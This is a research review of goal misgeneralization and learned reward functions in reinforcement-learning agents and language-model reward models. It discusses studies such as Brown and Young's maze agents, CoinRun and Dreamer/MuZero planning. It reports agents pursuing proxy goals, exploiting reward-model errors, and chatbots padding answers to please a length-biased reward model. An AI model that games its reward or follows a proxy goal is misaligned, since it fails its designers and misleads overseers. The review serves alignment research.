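*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an example that nobody designed to show the problem. An agent in a 3D world had to visit colored spheres in a certain order, which it didn't know at the start. It earned a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it was often accompanied by a bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow that bot. When Shah and colleagues substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than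 if it had moved at random. The agent's input included its past rewards, so it had the information to notice the mistake.

Training never rewarded the agent for following the partner. But it also required the network to predict the partner's position as a side exercise, which may have made the partner an especially easy feature to use. Shah and colleagues' framework shows only that the agent could have learned either goal. They attribute which one it learns to inductive bias and chance, and don't claim to have predicted the result.

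### Ranking the preferences of 108 agents

Each of those experiments compared one pair of candidate goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) wanted to use an agent's whole training history to predict what it will pursue. Their agents learned to reach an object in a small maze, earning a reward of 1 for reaching it and losing 0.1 for every other step. The object could be black, red or blue, and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring, which makes 12 possible goals.

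Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different one of the eight red or black goals. They left out blue in this second stage because they expected it to work like red. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all. For the tests they added a new color, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if any.

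Training had never asked the agents to choose between two rewarded objects, so their choices could have been a jumble. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score $V$ for each agent, using the Elo formula that chess federations use to rate players:

$$P(A\text{ before }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means the agent should reach $A$ first 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means 91%. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This figure leaves out near-ties and is an average over about 298 agents, including 190 additional agents that had trained with a second, worthless object in some of their mazes. A single ranking therefore describes most of what such an agent does. This doesn't show that the network contains a ranking, because the scores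 summarize only behavior.

Shape usually counted for more than color. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But the cross was the most influential feature, and an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and was only weakly drawn to diamonds. Black had the least influence. The maze walls were also black, so the color did little to make an object stand out.

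Preferences learned in the first stage of training persisted after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although the second stage had rewarded neither. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it learned a weaker preference for the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the result considerably. When the goals shared no feature, the order had no strong effect.

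### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young explain these effects with a small model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the 4.8 million weights of a real agent with a list $w$ of ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. Let $\phi$ be a list of ones and zeros that marks an object's color and shape. The object's value is

$$v=\phi\cdot Sw$$

where the saliency matrix $S$ determines how quickly the simulated agent comes to value each feature, and how much learning about one feature spills over to others. With one object in the maze, the probability of reaching it is $p=e^v/(1+e^v)$. Simulated training changes $w$ step by step to increase

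$$J=p+\tau\,h(p)$$

The term $h(p)$ is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest when $p$ is one half. It keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and $\tau$ sets its strength. The steps stop when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. If the list was $w_0$ before training on a goal with features $\phi$, it ends at approximately

$$w=w_0+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{T}\phi$$

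This is the point closest to $w_0$ where the goal has the required value. The two-weight reward predictor also ended at the solution closest to its starting weights.

A simple case reproduces the effects above. Assume that all features are equally salient, nothing spills over, and the required value is 1. Training on a red diamond from zero gives red 0.5 and diamond 0.5. A red cross is then worth 0.5 because it is red, so training on it in the second stage adds only the remaining 0.5, split equally between red and cross. The agent ends with red at 0.75, diamond at 0.5 and cross at 0.25. Diamond has kept its value and red has gained value, while cross has half the value it would have had if training had begun with the red cross.

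The fitted saliencies differ widely. On Brown and Young's scale for the strength of each feature, the cross has 8.9, the ring and the plus about 6.1 each, blue 4.8, red 4.5, the diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. If training starts from zero, these saliencies and the fitted spillovers imply that shape accounts for about two thirds of a red cross's value, but only 44% of a red diamond's. This fits the behavior of the two agents.

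The model uses the same 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. It predicted the more frequent choice in 87.71% of clear cases, or 79.03% after Brown and Young removed the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures come from the data used to fit the model. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.28% and 71.69%, so the earlier stage matters.

Tests on other data measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where lower is better and guessing all outcomes equally likely scores about 0.37. The error was 0.151 on the fitted data and 0.153 on held-out training histories. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training had an error of 0.185 on agents with two, which is a success because that version had never seen the effect of a second stage. But a version that treated both stages as simultaneous did almost as well as the full model,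 with an error of 0.153 on the fitted data. Either the order of the stages matters little overall, or the model doesn't yet capture how it matters.

Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. They modeled an object's value as the sum of the values of its features, which suits colored shapes but may not suit a goal such as keeping a house tidy. They also trained each agent from only one random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the training levels. Averaging over many agents partly makes up for this, but another agent with the same training history might have different preferences.

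### Why did color win in one study and shape in the other?

The yellow-gem agent appeared to go by color and most of Brown and Young's agents by shape. Image resolution may explain much of the difference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that the original game shrank each image so much that a square of the largest mazes was only two or three pixels wide, compared with 16 in Brown and Young's mazes. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When visible, each was only one to four colored pixels. The agent therefore often could not have chosen the red line, and it had little chance to learn about shapes.

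Low resolution can't be the whole explanation, though. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze in which both shapes were clearly visible and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. Most still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem. If the agents had just learned to seek yellow things, changing the line from red to green should have made no difference.

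Their explanation is that a computer image consists of red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line by using the green channel alone. On a black background, that agent can see a yellow gem but not a red line, and an agent that uses only the red channel can't see a green line. Nothing in training favors one channel over the other, except perhaps the colors of the background. In mazes with black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between preferring red lines and preferring green ones. Those that preferred green lines to red ones also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

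So the apparent preference for color over shape came partly from how computers store yellow. Brown and Young's red, blue and green each use one channel, so this confusion can't arise between them. The two studies also used different networks and shapes, and color outweighed shape in Brown and Young's study too when the shape was the diamond. Neither study supports a general rule that networks learn color before shape, or shape before color.

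Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 100 agents differed only in their random seed, yet some preferred the gem and others the green line. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Agents trained on a red line against black had only one color channel to use, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected them to learn the shape. But about half of them chose a red gem over a yellow line, for reasons still unknown.

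### What carries over to a reward head

These maze and CoinRun agents have no reward head. Their networks output actions and value estimates, and the game supplied the rewards. But a reward head also learns by gradient descent from correlated features, so it should tend to rely on whichever features are easiest to use. Incidental choices of resolution, color channels and random seed could affect it in the same way.

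Dense correlates are less likely to have this advantage in a reward head. A policy can learn to seek something common and useful even if that thing never earns a reward itself. But whenever it occurs alone, the recorded reward is zero, and training corrects a reward head that predicts more. So "moving right" is a good candidate for what the CoinRun policy learned, but it would be a poor one for a reward head trained on the same levels, because most steps to the right earned nothing, while "being at the right-hand end" would fit the rewards.

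A reward head also takes its input from the world model, so part of the bias may lie there. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes Dreamer-type agents whose reward predictor trains on the world model's latent states but cannot change them. If those states represented the wall prominently and the coin only faintly, the reward predictor would probably rely on the wall, and the rewards could not make the coin more prominent. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) reproduces Dreamer 4's world model and includes a variant in which errors in predicted reward also adjust the world model. In that reproduction, the reward head and the policy head read the same internal summary. They may therefore share some biases, but they could still learn different things because each has its own weights and training target.

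### Features that learned reward functions rely on

More direct evidence comes from preference-based reward learning, in which a network learns a reward function from comparisons between stretches of behavior. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it "reward confusion" when the learned function depends on a feature that only correlates with the intended reward. Comparisons constrain the learned function less than recorded rewards do, so the paper's experiments may overstate the problem for a reward head like Dreamer 4's.

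In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward functions for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. The functions correctly predicted 93 to 98% of held-out comparisons. One task was to feed a patient with a spoon. In training, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so its distance from the mouth and its signed position relative to the mouth decreased together. The learned function relied on the signed position, which keeps decreasing after the spoon passes the mouth, so it gave a higher reward for moving the spoon behind the patient's head than for feeding the patient.

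In another task, a robot arm had to reach a target. High joint speeds happened to be weakly correlated with high reward, and the learned reward function slightly rewarded speed. Removing joint angles and speeds from its input helped a lot. The same fix couldn't work in the feeding task, because the network needed the spoon's position but used it wrongly. Making the network larger didn't reliably help either.

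The format of the input can determine which feature a network learns to favor. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward functions to prefer a robot arm that handled the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube always had the same color during training, and the researchers then swapped the colors. They ran the experiment once with camera images as input and once with numbers describing the scene. The table gives the share of comparisons that the ordinary method, trained on one task at a time, judged correctly.

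| Task | Larger cube in training | Images, same colors | Images, swapped | Numbers, same colors | Numbers, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | Red | 83% | 17% | 98% | 54% |
| Pull | Red | 100% | 5% | 100% | 87% |
| Push | Blue | 100% | 61% | 100% | 99% |
| Place | Blue | 98% | 46% | 100% | 83% |

Guessing would score 50%, so a score of 5% means that the reward function almost always preferred the arm handling the smaller cube, as it would if it had learned the color. When the input was numbers instead of images, the same task and the same kind of judgments mostly produced a function that relied on size. The particular color also seems to matter, since with images, scores were much lower on the two tasks with a large red cube than on the two with a large blue one.

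In a related test, Hwang and colleagues gave the preferred behavior a different background color from the rejected behavior. After they swapped the backgrounds, accuracy was 23% on one task and 11% on another. In a two-task version of the cube experiment, increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task improved the ordinary method only marginally, as expected given that size and color coincided in every comparison.

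Location can mislead a reward function as it misled the mouse in the maze. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tried to teach a robot to keep its arm away from a laptop by moving the arm away from it. A cup that the robot didn't need to avoid stood beside the laptop. All four network designs they tried learned from these corrections to avoid the place where the laptop and the cup had first stood, rather than the laptop itself.

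For language models, engineers often train a reward model on judgments about which of two answers is better. Research reviewed in *DynaCF* (2026) finds that such models tend to favor long answers, certain formatting and confident wording. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) attributes this to ordinary training, which lets both the quality and the style of an answer influence the predicted reward. Many existing remedies depend on a list of suspect features drawn up in advance, as *DynaCF* points out, so they may miss features that nobody thought to list.

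## What happens when an agent plans with a wrong reward predictor?

A reward predictor that relies on the wrong feature is harmless until something acts on its ratings. A planning agent searches for the plans with the highest predicted reward, so it finds plans that the predictor overrates as well as plans that are good.

### Choosing the best-rated plan

Suppose an agent picks the highest-rated of ten equally good plans, and the predictor's rating of each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The chosen plan's rating is too high by about $1.5s$ on average, even though the predictor doesn't overrate plans in general. The average overestimate grows to about $3.2s$ with 1,000 plans and about $4.9s$ with a million.

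The agent loses nothing in this example, because the plans are equally good. It does lose when the predictor is less reliable about some plans than others. Suppose 99% of the plans are familiar and worth 1, and the predictor's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 1% are unfamiliar and worth 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for the errors. An agent that compares 100 such plans picks a worthless one about 11% of the time. This rises to about 62% with 1,000 plans, and to almost 100% with 10,000. The agent does worse as it compares more plans, even though the predictor stays the same.

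Optimization leads an agent to states where nobody has checked the predictor. The search selects states only for their predicted reward, so it favors those whose reward is overestimated, and large errors are most common where training data were thin.

Goodhart's law is the general pattern that a measure which tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people or programs optimize the measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that, in a wide range of environments, optimizing a stand-in for the true reward first raises the true reward and then lowers it. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that the law need not hold for every reward model. For example, if the plans' real values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and all plans are equally familiar, the best-rated of ten plans is really worth 1.1 on average, and the best-rated of 1,000 is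 worth 2.3. Half of the winner's apparent advantage is still error, but searching more plans keeps raising the real value of the one chosen.

### Wrong goals, exploitation and impossible states

In the coin game, the predictor that rated the wall alone at 0.8 and the coin alone at 0.2 gives its agent a coherent but wrong goal. Its errors depend on a feature, so they recur in every level. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent goes to the wall unless the wall is at least 14 steps farther away than the coin.

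In reward-model exploitation, the predictor's errors don't track any feature that would make sense as a goal. For example, the predictor might overrate one odd arrangement of pixels, and the same network retrained from another random seed would probably overrate a different one. An agent that finds such a state may behave bizarrely, and we can infer little from that behavior about what it would do elsewhere.

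Some cases are hard to classify as either a wrong goal or exploitation. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence*, a chatbot's reward model has learned to treat length as a sign of quality, so the chatbot learns to write needlessly long answers. Length is a real feature and the behavior is consistent, which suggests a wrong goal, but engineers usually describe the result as exploitation.

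*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) describes a failure that can happen even when the reward function is correct for every real situation. In a simple video game called Shooter, a spaceship fires at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 from the reward, an ordinary hit adds 10, and a bullseye adds 20. The explosion's shape shows the type of hit. The agent's world model predicts each pixel of the next frame from a small patch of pixels around it. In one experiment, the patch was too small to include a bullet just below the target, so the model predicted malformed explosions that never appear in the real game.

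Data from the real game don't determine what reward a malformed explosion should get, because a reward function could assign it any number and still be perfectly accurate about the game. Talvitie tried a handwritten rule that gave the correct reward for every real frame. The rule rewarded proper explosions but not malformed ones, so in imagination the agent lost reward for its shots and got none for its hits. Planning with this rule failed. A learned predictor did better, even when Talvitie trained it only on real frames, because its predictions happened to carry over to malformed explosions, a benefit he calls a coincidence.

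His remedy was to run the world model alongside the real game with the same actions, and to train the predictor to give each imagined frame the reward that the game gave at that step. He proves that the average error in the values predicted for imagined play is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(z_t,a_t)\big|\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the real state at step $t$, $z_t$ is the imagined one, $R$ is the true reward and $\hat R$ is the predicted reward. The expression has no separate term for errors in the imagined frames. A world model can draw nonsense and still be useful for planning, as long as the predictor gives the nonsense the right rewards. The proof assumes a deterministic game and imagined play that chooses actions without regard to the state, as random play does.

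The remedy worked in Shooter, where agents with the flawed world model did about as well as agents with a perfect one, provided the flawed model was also trained on its own predictions. *Perception into Imagination* uses the same idea by training reward heads on generated states. But the remedy can't correct a wrong goal if the coin lies against the wall in all the real play, because the real rewards fit both reaching the coin and reaching the wall.

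### How much can a reward error cost?

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, give a bound for agents that, like Dreamer 4, train on imagined sequences scored by a reward predictor. Let $J$ be the return of a policy in the real environment, and $\hat J$ its return in imagination. Then

$$|J-\hat J|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma}\;+\;\frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

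Here $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ is the reward predictor's largest error over all states and actions, and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ is the world model's largest error in predicting the next state. The constants $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ limit how fast the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change as their inputs change.

In the reward term, an error of $\varepsilon$ at every step adds up to $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \cdots = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. An error of 0.01 per step can therefore change the return by 1.0 with a discount of 0.99, and by 3.3 with Dreamer 4's discount of 0.997.

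The bound applies to one policy at a time, and an agent that chooses between policies can lose twice as much. At a discount of 0.99 and with a perfect world model, the agent may overestimate the value of the policy it chooses by 1.0 and underestimate the value of the best policy by 1.0. The chosen policy can then be worse than the best one by up to 2.0.

Timor and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics and require $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi) < 1$. At a discount of 0.99, this means the distance between two nearly identical situations can grow by only about 1% per step. That is unrealistic in Minecraft, where a single step can separate a safe ledge from a fall into lava. How the full bound behaves when the condition fails is an open question, though the reward term doesn't need the condition if the world model is exact.

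In tests on 525 small artificial problems, the bound always held but was usually very loose. The median bound was about 29 times the actual gap on one group of problems, about 286 times on the other, and about 65 times overall. In a few cases the actual gap came within 0.1% of the bound, so it can't be made much smaller for every problem. A typical agent will lose far less than the worst case, but we can't use the bound to tell in advance whether an agent is typical.

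A bigger practical difficulty is that $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ covers every state, including those left out of training. The coin predictor has no error on its training levels, but it is wrong by 0.8 about the wall without the coin. With a discount of 0.9, the bound is 8. If the wall is 5 steps away, the agent's predicted return is about 0.47 and its real return is 0, so the gap is much smaller than the bound. Still, an engineer who used the training error of 0 as $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ would calculate a gap of 0.

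Timor and colleagues also measured how quickly the errors shrink with more data. They used average squared error on held-out examples as a practical substitute for the largest error. Ten times as much data cut the reward predictor's error by a factor of about nine, but the world model's by only about 22%. The reward predictor's faster improvement makes sense because the reward is a single number, and it is encouraging for situations like those in training. But the held-out examples came from the same source as the training examples, so the result doesn't apply to a coin that has moved.

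### Why averaging removes noise but not bias

Some reward errors do little damage. Timor and colleagues prove that if each reward has a random error that averages zero and is independent of what the agent has done, a basic training method called REINFORCE still pushes the policy in the right direction on average. The noise makes individual updates less accurate, but its effect shrinks as the number of sequences grows.

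The outcome is different if the error is a fixed function of the state and action, $b(s,a)$. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde g]=g+\nabla_\theta B(\theta)$$

where $g$ is the correct update for the policy's weights $\theta$, and $B(\theta)$ is the total discounted bias that the policy collects. The extra term changes the policy so that it collects more bias. More sequences only make the agent learn this more reliably.

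Once trained, a reward head always gives the same output for the same input, so its errors are bias in this sense. The errors in rating the ten equally good plans were also bias. They varied randomly between plans but were fixed for each plan, so rating the winner again would not have revealed that it was overrated. Bias is harmless only if the agent's choices don't affect how much of it the agent collects, as with a constant bonus in episodes of fixed length.

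### Low training error and high regret

An agent's regret is the return it loses by following its policy instead of the best one. Low training error doesn't guarantee low regret. Suppose one state makes up a ten-thousandth of the training data. The predictor predicts a reward of 1 for it, although its true reward is 0, and is right about every other state. The predictor's average error on this data is only 0.0001. But if no other state has a reward above 0.5 and the agent can reach every state equally easily, it will go to the overrated state every time and earn nothing.

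A general inequality describes this. Let $e(s)$ be the predictor's error in state $s$, let $d_D(s)$ be the share of the training data in that state, and let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of the agent's time spent there. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|e(s)|\big]\;\le\;C\;\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[|e(s)|\big],\qquad C=\max_s\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_D(s)}$$

The left side is the average error over the states the agent visits, and the expectation on the right is the average error over the training data. $C$ is 10,000 if the agent spends all its time in the overrated state. If the agent visits a state that isn't in the training data, $C$ is infinite and the inequality puts no limit on the agent's average error.

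The agent's own training makes $C$ grow, because it changes where the agent goes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines this in language models, where engineers often fit a reward model to answers from an early version of the policy and then use it to train later versions. The paper shows that this gives an inconsistent estimate of the reward model that the later versions need, so even unlimited data from the early version might not produce the right one. Periodically refitting the reward model, with more weight on answers that the current policy is likely to give, substantially improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. Reweighting can't help with answers that the early version never gave.

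*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a related result about policies. Training that maximizes average return may stop at a policy that is very close to the best possible average but pursues the wrong goal once the environment changes. For example, if the coin is away from the wall in one training level out of 100, an agent that always runs to the wall collects the coin in the other 99 and comes within 1% of a perfect score. If the coin is away from the wall in every new level, the agent may never collect it. Training that minimizes the agent's worst expected regret would avoid this policy, because it does so badly in the rare level. Reward predictors can fail for the same reason, since a rare case contributes almost nothing to an average, however important it becomes later.

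### When a better world model makes the outcome worse

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that improving a failing planning agent's world model can make its behavior worse if its reward model is systematically biased, because better predictions don't correct the reward model's scores.

For example, suppose the coin lies 3 steps away, the wall lies 5 steps away, and the world model wrongly predicts that the agent will fall into a pit on the way to the wall. An agent with the wall-favoring predictor then goes to the coin instead, which is what the designers want. If engineers correct the world model's mistake, the agent goes to the wall and its true return falls from about 0.73 to 0.

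The paper supports this claim with an argument, not an experiment, so we don't know how often it happens in practice. The claim also doesn't hold for every kind of failure. In Shooter, for example, a better world model would have solved the problem by rendering explosions properly.

When the reward is right, a better world model should help, and Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, measured by how much. The policy controlled a team of five heroes in a battle game and trained only inside a learned world model. Its reward came from fixed rules about winning, damaging towers and so on, so a faulty reward head could not be to blame. The world model predicted the right number of tower falls in the games it had trained on, but 1.79 times too many in the policy's own games. Retraining the world model on the policy's games raised the share of real games won by 9.2 percentage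 points. (All these wins came from one of the two sides; nobody won from the other, including the game's built-in opponent when it played itself.)

### Why these agents stay close to familiar behavior

MuZero's predictions are less accurate for actions it is unlikely to take. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on three games: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and Atari's Breakout. The researchers then compared the total reward MuZero predicted with the total the game actually gave, for every possible sequence of four actions (eight in the pole game) from many starting points. The less likely MuZero was to take a sequence, the larger the error tended to be. In the pole and landing games, predictions from early in training were also badly wrong about the better policies that the same agents learned later. The study measured only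 the total, so the errors may come from the states MuZero imagines, its reward predictions or both.

MuZero plays well anyway, and part of the explanation is its policy prior, the set of action probabilities that guides its search. At each step of a simulated future, the search tries the action with the highest value of

$$Q(z,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

$Q(z,a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in hidden state $z$, $N(z,a)$ counts how often the search has tried it there, $\pi(a\mid z)$ is its prior probability, and $c$ is about 1.25. After 49 trials of other actions, an untried action with a prior of 0.5 gets a bonus of about 4.4, while one with a prior of 0.01 gets about 0.09. Since MuZero scales its values between 0 and 1, a search of 50 simulations may never try the second action, in which case the result is the same however much the predictor would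 have overrated it.

To see how much the prior matters, He and colleagues gave every action the same prior and replaced the value network with random imagined play. The search then failed completely in the landing game and in Breakout. In the pole game it worked somewhat, but much less well than a search using the game's real rules. The prior also limits what planning can achieve. With the prior in place, planning improved only modestly on the policy alone in the pole and landing games, and not at all in Breakout.

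Planning with learned models looks better in other tests. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* finds that errors in predicted value shrink or stay bounded when the search averages over many simulated steps, so MuZero can plan well in Go, Gomoku and Pong even when individual predictions are off. This fits the fact that averaging can partly cancel errors that vary from state to state (noise) but not an error that all the states share (bias). In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual returns differed little on a task in which an agent swings up a jointed pendulum, probably because the agent planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. None of these tests separated the true reward from a feature that had always accompanied it in training.

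A penalty for moving away from its imitation-trained policy keeps Dreamer 4 near familiar behavior. Hafner and colleagues set this penalty to 0.3 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the old one, which increases sharply when the new policy favors actions that the old one almost never takes. The penalty is about 0.2 for always taking an action that the old policy took half the time, and about 1.4 for always taking one that it took 1% of the time.

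How much protection does such a penalty give? In the standard case, where a policy maximizes predicted reward minus a penalty of this kind with weight $\beta$, *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the result is an exponential tilt of the old policy:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, the old policy took a certain action once in 1,000 times, and all the other actions have the same rating. If the predictor overrates this action by 2, the new policy takes it about 5% of the time, and if the predictor overrates it by 5, about 96% of the time. So the penalty protects well against moderate errors but poorly against very large ones. Dreamer 4 probably has some extra protection, because its update uses only the sign of the advantage.

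In Kieto's battle game, two training runs without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates, and did so repeatedly. The world model made avoiding fights and safely collecting experience points look rewarding, so the policy learned to stop fighting. None of Kieto's measurements inside the imagined games tracked the collapse. Imagined reward had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins, compared with 0.84 for the number of kills in real games. Adding the penalty prevented the collapse. With that penalty, no penalty for dying, and continual retraining of the world model, the policy went on to win 70.2% of the real games it played from the side that could win.

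*Dream to Remember* also penalizes departures from known actions when its robot trains on experience simulated by a learned model, but not when the robot trains in the real environment. This makes sense if the penalty is meant to guard against the model's errors.

None of these methods would do much about a coherent wrong goal. Running to the end of a level is familiar to an agent that did it throughout training, so a penalty on unfamiliar actions wouldn't stop it from running past a coin. The penalty might even make it harder for the agent to turn aside for the coin.

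### Training a second agent on a learned reward

An agent can behave well with a badly wrong learned reward function if the errors are in situations it doesn't encounter. One way to find such errors is to freeze the reward function and train a new agent on it from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, did this with reward functions learned from comparisons between stretches of behavior. A program made the comparisons, with some random mistakes, using the true reward, so the researchers could check the result exactly.

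In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied how long the original agent trained while the reward function was learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. Longer training made the original agent better. But it made the new agents worse, even though they trained on the reward functions that had gone with the better originals. (For each setting, the researchers learned ten reward functions and trained five new agents on each.)

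McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons had become too one-sided. A skilled agent produces mostly good behavior, so the reward function was trained on few examples of behavior improving from bad to good. A new agent starts by moving at random, and the reward function had seen little behavior of that kind. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, and longer training had no such clear effect in their simpler environments.

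The errors are easy to see in one of those simpler environments, which has two rooms and rewards the agent for staying in the inside one. The original agents mostly stayed there, so there was little data about the outside room, and some of the learned reward functions gave states in it high values for no good reason, which McKinney and colleagues call "reward delusions". Some of the new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Averaging the outputs of five reward networks removed the failures.

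McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward function can't train a new agent has really learned a policy rather than a reward function, though the reward function helped it learn. A reward head fitted to recorded rewards, such as Dreamer 4's, may be more robust. But Dreamer 4's policy also starts by imitating human play, so its success doesn't show that its reward head could train an agent that began by pressing keys at random.

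### The missing coin test

The direct demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, including *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used agents without world models. No published experiment appears to have trained a Dreamer or MuZero agent with the coin against the wall and then moved the coin.

The closest experiment is by Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. They trained MuZero on 500 levels of each of 16 games from Procgen, the collection that includes CoinRun, and tested it on new levels. After 30 million frames of training, MuZero outperformed the best earlier methods, which had trained for 200 million. But the same generator produced the training and test levels, and in CoinRun it always puts the coin at the far end, so a MuZero agent that valued reaching the end would have scored as well as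 one that valued the coin.

We therefore have good reason to expect planning agents to pursue wrong goals, but only by combining separate findings. Learned reward functions rely on correlates, and agents that optimize a wrong reward function get the wrong results. We can't predict from these findings how a particular agent would behave. For example, a MuZero agent's reward predictor might rate the coin correctly while its policy prior kept steering the search toward the end of the level, and the agent could then run past the coin.

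## Which part of the agent holds its end when the parts disagree?

If an agent's reward predictor favors the coin but its policy takes the agent past it, the agent's goal is unclear. The reward predictor, value function and policy are separate learned functions. Training makes them agree on the training levels, but nothing ensures that they agree elsewhere.

### The actor and the critic in CoinRun

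*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a direct test of this on the CoinRun agent, which kept running to the end of the level after the coin had moved. The agent had an actor (the policy) and a critic (the value function), but no reward predictor.

Langosco and colleagues first tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also calculated how strongly each part of an image affected the estimate, and found that the wall at the end of the level mattered at least as much as the coin there.

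For the second part, they changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. An agent that followed its critic would have stopped there, or come back after passing through. The designers wanted the agent to reach the coin, and the critic's estimate was highest near the wall, but the actor kept moving right.

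Nothing in training made the actor and the critic agree about what lies beyond the wall. The episode ended when the agent touched the coin, so the actor never had to learn to stop and the critic never had to evaluate a state on the far side. The finished actor also doesn't use the critic's output, so the agent would have taken the same steps if the researchers had deleted the critic before the test. It would therefore be misleading to say that the agent acted against its better judgment. The result matters more for training because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, an actor could learn a wrong goal even from a critic that had learned the true value function.

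The two parts may rely on different features because they do different jobs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that an actor needs features for choosing actions, while a critic needs features for predicting returns. If both share one network, training that favors one can leave the other with poor features. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that actors and critics with separate networks specialize in different information. The actor benefited from training that encouraged it to extract information common to all levels. This may be what happened in CoinRun. "Go right and jump over things" works in every level, but a critic has to estimate how soon the reward will come, which is easier if it detects the wall.

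### Adding a reward predictor

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steve Byrnes describes a world-model agent that predicts immediate reward as well as long-term value, so it has a third part that can disagree with the other two.

In Dreamer 4, the reward, value and policy heads can generalize differently even though they draw on the same network. Hafner and colleagues froze that network during imagination training while they updated the value and policy heads.

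An agent that searches may head for different places depending on how far ahead it looks. Suppose its reward predictor is right and gives 1 for the coin and 0 for the wall alone, but its value function, like the CoinRun critic, expects a reward of 1 at the wall. The coin lies 3 steps to the left, the wall lies 5 steps to the right, and the discount is 0.9. If the agent looks 2 steps ahead, it finds no reward in either direction, so the value function decides:

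$$\text{right: } 0.9^2\times0.9^3\approx0.59\qquad\text{left: } 0.9^2\times0.9^7\approx0.39$$

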